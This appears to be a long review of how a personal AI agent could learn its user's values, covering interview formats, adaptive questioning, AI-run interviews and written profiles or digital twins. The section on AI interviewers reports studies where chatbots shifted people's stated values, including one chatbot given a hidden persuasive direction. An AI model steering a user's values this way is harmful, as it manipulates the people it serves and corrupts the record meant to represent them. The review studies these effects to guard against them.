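A choice usually fits several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of ratings of AI replies. A user wrote a message with made-up words, and both replies asked what it meant. The rater preferred the longer reply. An observer might infer that the rater likes detail, but the rater's written explanation was about tone. The rater found the shorter reply "a little snarky".

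Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn explanations like this into general principles. They grouped similar principles and kept those that best predicted the raters' choices. They then added principles from a separate survey about how AI should behave, because people rarely mention uncommon dangers when explaining a particular choice. Similarly, Ines wouldn't mention her bank statements when explaining her choice between flights.

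When 51 people compared the resulting ten principles with ten that a model had inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred the first set for their own use. But another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference for either set. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because only the first set included principles from the survey. Many people said they preferred that set for its attention to safety, ethics or fairness. Participants also rated how well each principle would hold up over time, but these ratings are predictions rather than a second measurement. Bell and colleagues describe the principles as candidates that people still need to discuss and ratify.

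Reasons can also show which concern should take priority in a given situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed each person about how an AI should answer a difficult message, such as a request for advice about abortion. It then wrote a "values card" summarizing what the person thought the AI should pay attention to when answering. These cards are more specific than single words like "freedom". For example, one is about whether the AI can help the user find people with more life experience to talk to.

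Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which was wiser for that situation. Each judgment became an arrow from one card to another, labeled with the situation, and the arrows together formed a *moral graph*. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and participants reported coming away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the graph to combine many people's values, but a personal agent could use the same structure for one person. One arrow could record that saving money comes first on Ines's ordinary trips, and another that arriving early comes first when her father is ill. A single ranking would lose that exception. But the arrows contain no amounts, so the agent can't use them to decide whether three hours are worth $60. People who feel well represented at the end of an interview also may not feel the same about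 its results a month later.

Some people revise their views while they explain them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants said which facts about patients should count, chose between patients in three pairs, and explained their choices. In the first pair, the interviewers set two facts the participant had just called relevant against each other.

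Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while reasoning about it. One had said that the hours a patient could work afterwards shouldn't count, but then started to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. An interviewer who stopped at the first answer would have missed these changes. Six participants were unsure about their judgments.

The explanations also included rules that a list of weights would leave out. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small next to a five-year difference in life expectancy. The same person considered whether someone had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Many participants said that weighing the facts best matched how they had decided, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how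 much. Ines might explain that she ignores any difference of less than an hour. The agent should save that rule, but it will still need another method to find her price.

Nobody asked the 20 participants again later, so it isn't clear whether their revised views lasted. People who look for a reason also tend to favor the most prominent feature, as in the road safety experiment, so asking Ines to justify every answer could give too much weight to concerns that are easy to put into words. Asking for reasons also takes time, and some of the kidney interviews ran past 45 minutes even though they covered only one kind of decision.

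### Information and other people

Some answers change because the person has to guess at missing facts. Several of the kidney participants wanted to know more about the patients before deciding. Keswani and colleagues note that people may become inconsistent if they fill such gaps with different assumptions at different times. If Ines doesn't know whether the agent stores the email it reads, she may assume on Monday that it does and on Thursday that it doesn't. Telling her whether it does could steady her answer without changing her values.

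Deliberation adds discussion with other people. In a simple version, the interviewer gives Ines the relevant facts, she discusses the question with people who see it differently, and she then answers in private. If the agent will read her whole inbox, she could talk to one friend who lets an agent do this and another who refuses. She should probably also talk to her brothers, who have a stake in her decision because the agent would see their messages. They may raise concerns she wouldn't have thought of alone.

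There is little evidence for this format. The kidney interviews sometimes indicate the effects of discussion, but each involved only one participant and an interviewer. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberation affected how strongly people held their preferences, but a stronger preference isn't necessarily more durable. They suggest that discussion may be desirable if it leads to a better account of a person's final view. Second thoughts and discussion explained few of the changed answers in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's moral dilemma study.

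Deliberation takes several people's time, so it makes sense only for decisions with large or lasting effects. It fails if Ines adopts her older brother's view to keep the peace and goes back to her own when he leaves. The interviewer can guard against this by writing down her answer before the discussion and asking her again in private some days later.

### Adaptive questioning

All these formats require a lot of effort from the person. Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call *active learning*, is meant to reduce that effort by using each answer to choose the next question. Suppose the agent knows only that Ines's price for an hour is between $3 and $167. It first asks whether she would pay $85 an hour. If she says no, it discards the upper half of the range and asks about $44. Five answers narrow the width of the range from $164 to about $5.

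This works well if her answers are reliable. But suppose her father has just called from the hospital, and she says yes to the first question, although she would normally pay about $33. Every later question will then be about prices above $85, and the agent will end up with a precise figure that is far too high. Better methods assign probabilities to different prices and never rule any out, so they can recover, but only after enough new answers outweigh the old ones.

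In the 2024 paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues tested how well such methods recover. They simulated people who choose by adding up weighted facts, and changed the weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some of these people then used only their most important fact, some started to use more facts, and others switched to an unrelated set of weights. The researchers compared how well two adaptive methods and randomly picked questions predicted each person's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

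With five facts, the better adaptive method generally recovered, overtaking random questioning within about 20 questions even after a complete switch of weights. With ten facts and a later change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, up to the end of the 50 questions. Their early questions had targeted weights that the person no longer used.

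The simulations also separated two kinds of noise. If a simulated person had fixed weights but wavered on close calls, the better adaptive method still beat random questions. If the weights themselves varied from question to question, the adaptive methods had almost no advantage. Adaptive questioning can therefore cope with wavering on close calls, but it relies on stable underlying weights, which an interviewer can't assume when trying to find out whether a person's values are stable.

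These results come from simulated people, who never get tired or react to the order of the questions, so results with real people could be better or worse. Adaptive methods also ask different questions in each session, so answers can't be compared across sessions unless the interviewer includes a few questions that stay the same every time.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | Direct evidence of stability | Plausible argument | Cost | How it fails |
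|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sessions | Measures how often answers change, but many people's weights kept varying | One odd day has less influence on a majority answer | Several sessions | Repeats the same bias each time |
| Two methods, with the person resolving differences | Shows that methods disagree, not that resolved answers last | Comparing answers reveals what each left out | Two sessions and some arithmetic | The person splits the difference |
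| Practice on hard trade-offs | Some gains in consistency within one sitting, with no later check | People learn new trade-offs by making them | A dozen or more choices | The person learns the pattern of the questions |
| Asking for reasons | Four of 20 people revised a view while reasoning, with no later check | Reasons reveal rules and exceptions | A long conversation | Favors concerns that are easy to explain |
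| Deliberation | Some effect on how strongly people hold preferences | Shared facts remove the need to guess | Several people's time | The person defers to others |
| Adaptive questioning | Simulations only, with poor results after some large changes | Fewer questions reach the same precision | Few questions, but special software | Early answers mislead later questions |

An interviewer with two half-hour sessions can combine several of these for the trade-offs that matter most. In the first session, Ines answers a plain question, explains her answer and practices on a dozen hard choices. A week later, she answers by a different method, and the interviewer shows her any answers that conflict with those from the first session. This plan is reasonable to try, but it hasn't been tested.

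### When the format shapes the answer

A format may settle an unsettled question by pushing the person towards one answer. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) shows how this can happen in an earlier experiment with job offers. The researchers told 80 students that one of the two companies was in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which was which. When the company with the private office and short commute had the good location, 92% of the students chose it, but 72% chose the other company when that one had the good location.

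The students then adjusted their other ratings to match. Those who took the job with the private office and short commute now rated offices and commutes as more important, although the company's location didn't affect either. Students' ratings of the different features were hardly related before the choice, but were much more consistent with each other afterwards. As with anchored prices, a tester who checked only for consistency would have thought that choosing had improved the answers.

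The shift can also start before the person decides. In a second experiment, the researchers left out the location and told students to postpone their decision because one company might be bought. Students who were leaning towards the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings in its favor, although the shift was not clear among those leaning the other way. An interviewer therefore can't avoid the problem by asking for ratings before the final choice. If the fast flights in Ines's practice questions always land at the nicer airport, she may start to value speed more. The interviewer should vary such details so they don't always favor the same side.

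Checking an answer against what the person does later is an imperfect safeguard, because answering questions can also affect behavior. For example, asking people what they plan to buy may make them more likely to buy it. If Ines books a fast flight after saying that time matters to her, she may be acting on a preference that the interview created.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the answer is for. Payne and colleagues argue that the rules for measuring preferences should account for whether the purpose is design or prediction. When the agent books a routine flight, it is mostly trying to predict what Ines would have booked herself, so any influence from the interview is an error. Email access is closer to design, because she has no existing policy for the agent to predict and needs to decide on one. Facts and arguments should influence that decision, but question order and the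 choice of examples should not.

To tell these influences apart, the interviewer can save Ines's plain answer before using any other format, then ask what changed her mind if she later answers differently. If she says, "I hadn't realized you would see my brothers' messages," she has a reason that she can still check next month. If she says, "You kept asking about privacy, so I suppose it matters," the new answer probably came from the interview, and the agent should leave the question open.

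## Letting an AI conduct the interview

An agent that interviews its own user decides how often to raise privacy and which other topics to raise. Its follow-up questions can bring out reasons that Ines would never have put on a form, but the conversation can also change what she says she values. This seems to happen even when the AI hasn't been told to persuade anyone.

### What an AI interviewer adds

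The main reasons to use an AI are cost and scale. A form costs almost nothing to send to thousands of people, but it covers only what its designer thought to ask. A human interviewer can follow up on a surprising answer, but needs training and pay and can talk to only one person at a time. An AI can follow up with everyone at once. It also keeps much the same manner throughout, which *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) gives as one reason for using an AI to interview over 1,000 people.

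Some evidence suggests that people say more to an AI interviewer. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a small AI model or a trained but non-expert person. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes this to people taking longer to compose questions. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific (3.8 compared with 3.5), though that difference could be chance. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions.

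An AI conversation can also bring out things that a long questionnaire misses. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration for around ten minutes, then gave them a standard set of survey questions. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, had fairly similar average scores on restricting immigration (5.2 and 6.6 on an 11-point scale), but social cohesion took up 19% of what the SPD supporters said and 9% of what the FDP supporters said. Most participants felt the conversation captured their views better, although many would still choose the questionnaire next time. These opinions come only from people who finished, and dropping out was most common among those who had to speak aloud.

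Neither experiment measured honesty, so the case for AI interviewers rests on fuller answers and not on franker ones.

Fuller answers may still leave out what an agent needs. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 people for about an hour, with ten broad questions and three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then made choices in 25 dilemmas, and another AI tried to predict them. It scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7%. Among 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the tailored follow-ups were no more useful than the fixed ones.

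The transcripts did help the AI guess people's personality types. But when Su and colleagues had a third AI review the transcripts behind the wrong predictions about the dilemmas, in 85% of cases it found nothing that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviewer had asked about broad areas of life and not about decisions like those in the dilemmas, so the result is mainly a reason for an agent that will book Ines's flights to ask her about flights rather than rely on general conversation.

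### What to raise, how to summarize and when to stop

An interviewer can steer people without saying anything false or giving an opinion. *SparkMe* (2026) treats a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or implicitly judges an answer. In an automated audit of two AI interviewers, only two questions from one and three from the other received the worst score. These results are reassuring about individual questions, but the audit can't show whether the selection of questions is lopsided. If the agent asks Ines "How do you feel about your privacy?" in six different forms and never mentions cost, she may conclude that privacy is what she ought to care about, even though the question itself is fair.

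An agent can influence a person's answers just as much by how it summarizes them. Suppose Ines says that she hates wasting money but would pay for more time with her father. The agent could reply, "So price comes first, with exceptions for family," or "So time with your father comes first, within reason." Both are fair summaries of what she said. If she would agree with whichever one she heard, the agent has chosen her priority for her.

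The decision to stop matters too. In *ConvScale* (2026), an AI planner checks after each answer whether it has enough information, and then probes further, moves on or ends the interview. That saves time, but it can bias the record if some answers satisfy the planner sooner than others. Suppose Ines turns down the more expensive flight 85% of the time. If the agent accepts a "yes" immediately but asks again after a "no", up to three times in all, and her answers are independent, it will record a "yes" with probability

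1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39

If it had asked once, the probability would have been 0.15. The agent should therefore fix the number of follow-ups in advance and apply the same rule whatever she answers.

Long interviews also tire people. Wuttke and colleagues found that after about the tenth exchange, typed answers shortened much more than spoken ones. After testing their interviewer before the study, they kept an older model, GPT-4o, because GPT-5 wandered off topic and asked too many follow-up questions when given the same instructions. An AI interviewer may therefore need retesting after a model update.

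### A neutral conversation that shifted reported values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an AI conversation can unintentionally shift values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real request for advice, wrote what they would recommend, and completed a third of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. One request came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner was happy. Another came from a 23-year-old who wanted to move out but provided most of the care for a younger sibling. All three requests set the person's own interests against obligations to others, and the researchers varied the order of the requests.

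Only the second round differed between groups. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text on the same screen and couldn't reply to it. The researchers had compiled this text from the three models' summaries of the request.

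The outcome was a score for *personal focus*:

personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*) / 7 − (5*C* + 5*T*) / 10

Here *O* is the average rating for openness to change, *E* for self-enhancement (achievement and power), *C* for conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and *T* for self-transcendence (concern for others). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating across the whole form, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't appear to have different priorities. They then compared each chat group's change since the first round with the control group's change.

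Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen more in the chat groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) for ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 (0.37) for Gemini, based on ratings from 1 to 6. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move someone in the middle of the group past 64–70% of it. All the groups had started slightly on the social side, and the three chat groups crossed to the personal side. The change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants didn't report caring much less about other people.

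By the end of the third round, which involved no AI, the chat groups' scores differed from the control group's by −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The chat groups' own scores had fallen by only 0.20 to 0.27 points, so their recovery was incomplete. Roughly a third of the gap closed because the control group kept drifting towards personal focus. The third round took only about six minutes and used a different request, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to time and how much to the new topic. An agent that writes its user's profile as soon as the conversation ends would record the shift near its peak.

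The control group read the same requests, answered the same questionnaire and saw AI-written text under the same label, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. But the chat groups spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round and had to put their thoughts into words. The control group's fixed text only restated points already in the request, while a live model could add new ones. The shift could have come from the models' choice of topics, extra thinking, or both. The experiment also can't show that the cause was specific to AI, because it had no group that talked to a person.

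The participants also discussed a stranger's problem, whereas a values interview would have asked what mattered in their own lives. Ines knows far more about her father than about a stranger's partner, which might make her harder to influence. She might also talk for longer and reveal more, which could make her easier to influence. The experiment is good evidence that a short, apparently neutral conversation can affect people's answers to a questionnaire they complete right after it, but we can't use it to predict how much a setup interview would influence her.

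People's opinions of the AI were little help in identifying who had shifted. Seven ratings, including trust, likeability and reply quality, together explained 7.5% of the differences in how far people shifted, which was not statistically significant. Asking Ines whether the interviewer seemed fair is therefore a poor check for such a shift.

### When the chatbot is trying to persuade

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each, and the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating each of the other four acts, participants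 chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Average ratings of the acts that people hadn't discussed didn't change significantly.

The two-week figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect. It pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues found that, for acts people hadn't discussed, ratings that started above 5 had also fallen two weeks later. Those ratings hadn't fallen within the session, so the evidence for an immediate persuasive effect is stronger.

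The chatbot's instructions read much like advice for a good interviewer. The chatbot was to restate the event without judging it, ask for the person's reasons, offer another perspective, summarize where they agreed and end with an open question. It also had a hidden direction, which determined the considerations it raised. Participants found it no more convincing and no less likeable than the chatbot that talked about pets.

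Since the neutral chats avoided the moral question, they don't show that discussing it neutrally is harmless. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. In it, 336 Americans discussed defense spending with a chatbot that argued for less, argued for more or stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for less, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for more and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. The two declines did not differ significantly from each other.

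This doesn't establish that neutral discussion reduced support. The change within the neutral group was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the study had no comparison group that went without a conversation. The paper's figures also show that more people in the neutral group raised their preference than lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with a negative average. Still, an interviewer can't assume that instructions to be neutral will leave people's answers unchanged.

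### Being asked can also change the answer

Reported values can also shift without an AI. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments, mostly with university students. In one, pictures of Western culture raised bicultural participants' ratings of personal-focus values by 0.40 standard deviations, about as much as the AI conversations did.

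Other experiments in the review are closer to an interview. After Gregory Maio and James Olson asked people to list reasons why values such as helping others were or weren't important to them, the participants rated those values higher. The proposed explanation is that people treat widely shared values as truisms. They agree that equality or kindness matters but have rarely needed to say why, so working out the reasons can change how strongly they feel. If the agent asks Ines why family matters to her, she may then rate it higher than she would have before.

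These experiments show the effect of giving reasons, which involves more than filling in a rating scale. They don't show that the earlier rating was better, since Ines may understand herself better after thinking. Some changes can last, as in another experiment where a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had an effect four weeks later. That exercise used persuasive reading and writing tasks, which no interviewer should copy.

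### Four precautions

Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, measuring them again after a delay, and collecting them by some independent method. They didn't test whether these steps produce a better profile. A fourth precaution is to keep the transcript.

Ines should answer a short written form before the AI says anything. Experiments have shown that comparing answers from before and after a conversation can detect an average shift in a group, but this works less well for one person. The short questionnaires that Rahman and colleagues used had an average reliability of about 0.76. At that level, the difference between two of Ines's scores has a typical error of √(2 × (1 − 0.76)), or about 0.69 standard deviations, which is larger than any of the shifts they found. The form should therefore also include the few trade-offs that matter most for the agent's decisions,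 so that it can ask her about any answer that changes.

The agent should put the same trade-offs to her again about a week later, without discussing them first. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that this would remove a passing emphasis, but the one by Teng and colleagues suggests that it may not remove the effect of persuasion. Neither experiment tested whether the later answers better predicted what people went on to choose.

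A second interviewer would be a useful check on the agent. A friend or a paper form would be better for this than an AI from another company, which may not be independent enough. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in the same direction, and the differences between them were too small to detect. Rogers and Carlsen compared AI and human interviewers, but each student met only one, so the experiment can't show whether both would record the same values for the same person.

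The transcript should be kept with the interviewer's instructions and the name of the model, because a hidden aim like the one Teng and colleagues gave their chatbot might not be obvious from the conversation alone. This matters for OpenClaw, which deletes its setup script after the first run. With these records, somebody can count how often each topic came up and see who mentioned it first. Checking who mentioned it first is useful because people pick up an AI's language. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' advice shared more words with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same request. If Ines says she wants to "protect her boundaries" four messages after the agent used that phrase, the profile should record that the agent said it first. Researchers have used transcripts to find leading questions and borrowed words,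 but have not yet shown that correcting for either makes a profile more accurate.

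## Turning the answers into a written profile

A long interview produces far more text than an agent will read each time it acts. In the largest set of AI interviews mentioned so far, people's answers averaged about 6,500 words (35,000 characters), while OpenClaw gives its model at most 4,000 characters of USER.md. Someone has to shorten the record, and usually the agent does it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes any language-model simulation of an individual as "by design a lossy representation", and a written profile also loses information.

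### Three ways to store one answer

Suppose the agent asks Ines on 14 June whether she would pay $60 more to arrive three hours sooner. She says, "Probably not. I hate wasting money. If Dad's waiting up for me, then maybe. I don't know."

A transcript keeps the question, her hesitation and the exception for her father. But the agent has to interpret her words again before every booking, and it may read them as a refusal one day and as a maybe the next.

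A list of scores requires interpreting the answers only once. Ines might get 5 out of 6 for saving money, which the agent can compare with her score for family or her score for saving next year. But the scores omit the exception and anything the questionnaire's designers left out. For example, the 19 values scored by the current Portrait Values Questionnaire don't include thrift.

A short description has room for the exception, and Ines can read it, but the writer decides what to omit. If the agent writes "Ines is careful with money", nobody reading the file will know that she mentioned her father.

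### Predicting people from a transcript

Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran the best-known test of how much a model can learn from an interview transcript, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and the games. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

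In the 2024 version of the paper, which used GPT-4o, the model gave the same survey answer as the person 68.85% of the time. People repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *self-consistency ratio*:

ratio = model's accuracy / person's own consistency = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The often-repeated figure of 85% means that the model matched people's answers 85% as well as those people did when they answered again two weeks later.

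Participants also wrote a brief paragraph about their background and personality. When the model had only that paragraph, the ratio was 0.70. In a late 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with others. The model was now right 69.4% of the time with the transcript and 59.7% with the paragraph. The paragraph contributed little, since giving everybody the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time.

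The participants hadn't written their paragraphs with these questions in mind, so a paragraph about specific trade-offs might do better. But a user who describes themselves in a few general sentences probably tells the agent very little it can use.

Even the transcripts didn't help predict choices in the economic games, in which players decided, for example, how much money to share. The 2024 version reported a ratio of 0.66 for the games, based on correlations. In the revision, predictions from the transcripts missed by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone did equally well, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when money is at stake. An agent that spends Ines's money makes choices more like those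 in the games than those in the survey.

### What the self-consistency ratio hides

The ratio makes a reasonable allowance for people's wavering, but it makes the most allowance for the people whose answers are least reliable.

If someone answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, he matches his earlier answers half the time. Any model also matches them half the time, even if it knows nothing about him. Dividing the model's accuracy by his consistency gives 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, so the model appears to represent him perfectly even though his answers reflect no preferences.

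The ratio can also exceed 1 for people with real preferences, and it can rise as predictions get worse. If Ines gives her usual answer 85% of the time, two of her answers match about 74.5% of the time. A model that always predicts her usual answer is right 85% of the time, so its ratio is 0.85 / 0.745, or about 1.14. If she gave her usual answer only 70% of the time, the model would be right less often, but its ratio would rise to 0.70 / 0.58, or about 1.21.

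A high ratio may also reflect what most people have in common. In the revised figures, giving everybody the most common answer earns a ratio of 59.3 / 79.5, or 0.75, before the model learns anything about anyone. (People's own consistency was 79.5% on the remaining questions.) Subtracting that baseline gives a better idea of what the interview added:

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

The transcripts closed half the gap between the accuracy of a generic guess and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. That is a substantial gain, but a more modest claim than "85% as well". Anyone deciding whether to rely on a profile should also ask for the raw accuracy, because Ines ends up with the wrong booking whether the model misread her or she wavered.

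### Long records, little individual detail

A language model that receives a record of one person and answers new questions as that person would is often called a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building digital twins, with the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices. The researchers held back some of the answers and asked those questions again at least two weeks later.

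On the held-back questions, twins built from a person's full record scored 71.7%, and the people themselves scored 81.7% when they answered again, a ratio of 0.88. But this scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so a prediction of 6 on a seven-point scale earns 83% if the person answered 5. Even random guessing therefore scores 59.2%, a ratio of 0.72.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on topics from privacy to luxury goods, and compared their answers with those of their digital twins.

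| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Using hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over using no information about them. The full record looks better on correlation, because correlation measures whether the twin of someone who answered higher than other people also answered higher, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak.

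Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran six other models, some of them newer, on the Twin-2K-500 data. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. The twins could also give uniform answers where people were divided. About 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, while Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% for five of the models. If Ines were among the 45%, her twin would probably accept the vaccine on her behalf. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality questionnaires, too, models often stayed close to typical answers, and that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

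The revised results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. When the model had both the interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the person's answers 73% of the time and matched the predictions of a model given no information about the person 64% of the time, so it was clearly using individual information. The results probably differ partly because those survey answers came from the same survey as the questions the model had to predict, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tested new topics. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. For an agent that books flights, the safer conclusion is that a record of Ines's flight choices will be more useful than a long record of everything else.

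### How much shortening loses

A short record might work nearly as well as a long one if the model can use little of what the long one contains. Park and colleagues had a language model turn the interviews into bullet points, which removed people's way of speaking and kept the facts. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell to 67.1%.

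Toubia and colleagues found a larger loss. Twins built from a summary scored 68.0%, compared with 71.7% for twins built from the full text, so the summaries kept about 70% of the full text's advantage over random guessing.

In other tests, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model write profiles of 100 people from the same dataset. Each profile had three parts: who the person is and what they know, how they make decisions, and what they value. The last part included their budget, attitude to risk and what they would pay for things. These shorter profiles predicted people's answers about 1.2 percentage points better than the full record did, with either of two small models.

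Free-form profiles of the same length did worse at predicting whether people would buy a product at a given price, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Deleting the headings from the three-part profiles made no clear difference, so the content seems to have mattered more than the layout. Adding the part about what people value improved the predictions, but adding the part about how they decide mostly didn't. The effects were small, and when Ye and colleagues counted each of the 17 tasks equally, the overall advantage over the full record was significant for only one of the two models.

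Purchases are the closest thing in this dataset to what Ines's agent does, and they were hard for the models to predict. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model with the full record correctly predicted 57% of people's yes-or-no purchase decisions in one survey wave and 56% in another. Random guessing would get 50%. With a shorter representation, which the researchers had developed on other people and products, the model got 62% and 63%. The test included only 30 people, but the result is another sign that a writer who knows which decisions are coming can produce a shorter and better profile.

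### Measuring what a profile retains

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, developed a way to measure how much information remains when ratings are converted to text. They randomly split each person's ratings of things such as political statements or offensive comments into two parts. One language model read the first part and wrote a *value profile*, a description of the values that would explain the ratings. A second model, trained on other people's data, read the profile and predicted the ratings in the second part.

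The second model gives a probability to every possible rating. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose, so a lower loss means better predictions. The researchers trained one version of this model with no information about the person, one with the profile, and one with the original ratings. The share of information retained is

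retained = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with ratings)

Suppose the loss is 0.70 with neither the ratings nor the profile, 0.50 with the ratings and 0.56 with the profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.14, so the profile retains 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

In each of the four large datasets, profiles written by the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, retained more than 70%. In three of them, the raters were people. The fourth covered moral judgments, and the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate "rater", so that result is weaker evidence about individuals.

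The 70% is a share of what the model could learn from a person's ratings, not of everything the person values. If the ratings revealed little about those values, the profile captured little too. The model that read the profiles had also been trained for that task, unlike an off-the-shelf agent.

This test can miss some errors. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several values could explain the same ratings and that the model writing the profile may pick one arbitrarily. If Ines turns down three expensive flights from the same airline, the model might write that she is thrifty when she dislikes the airline. Both explanations fit her past choices, and the difference will matter only when another airline offers an expensive flight.

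### Choosing what the model sees

A profile can retain the right information and still have little effect on what the model does. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared ways of putting a person's values into practice. They took 152 profiles, chosen to differ as much as possible, from a survey in which 959 Americans had completed the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They then had language models answer requests for advice in which two values conflicted, such as ambition and family. The full set contained 1,501 AI-written scenarios, and the researchers reserved some for testing.

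In one condition, the model received the whole profile in words, with each of the 19 values labeled on a range from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". In another, it received only the values that mattered for the request. To find these, the researchers multiplied two numbers for each value:

*s* = *u* × *r*

Here *u* is the person's score for the value relative to their own average, and *r* is another model's rating of how relevant the value is to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose Ines asks about a promotion that would take her further from her father. Her scores might be +1.4 for caring, +0.8 for security and −0.6 for achievement, with relevances of 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.4, 0.4 and −0.6. The model would be told to emphasize caring and security, the two highest, and to give achievement less weight.

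An AI judge rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own scores. A correlation of 1 means that both put the values in the same order.

| What the main model received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Demographic facts | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
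| The most relevant values only | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training for those values | 0.52 |

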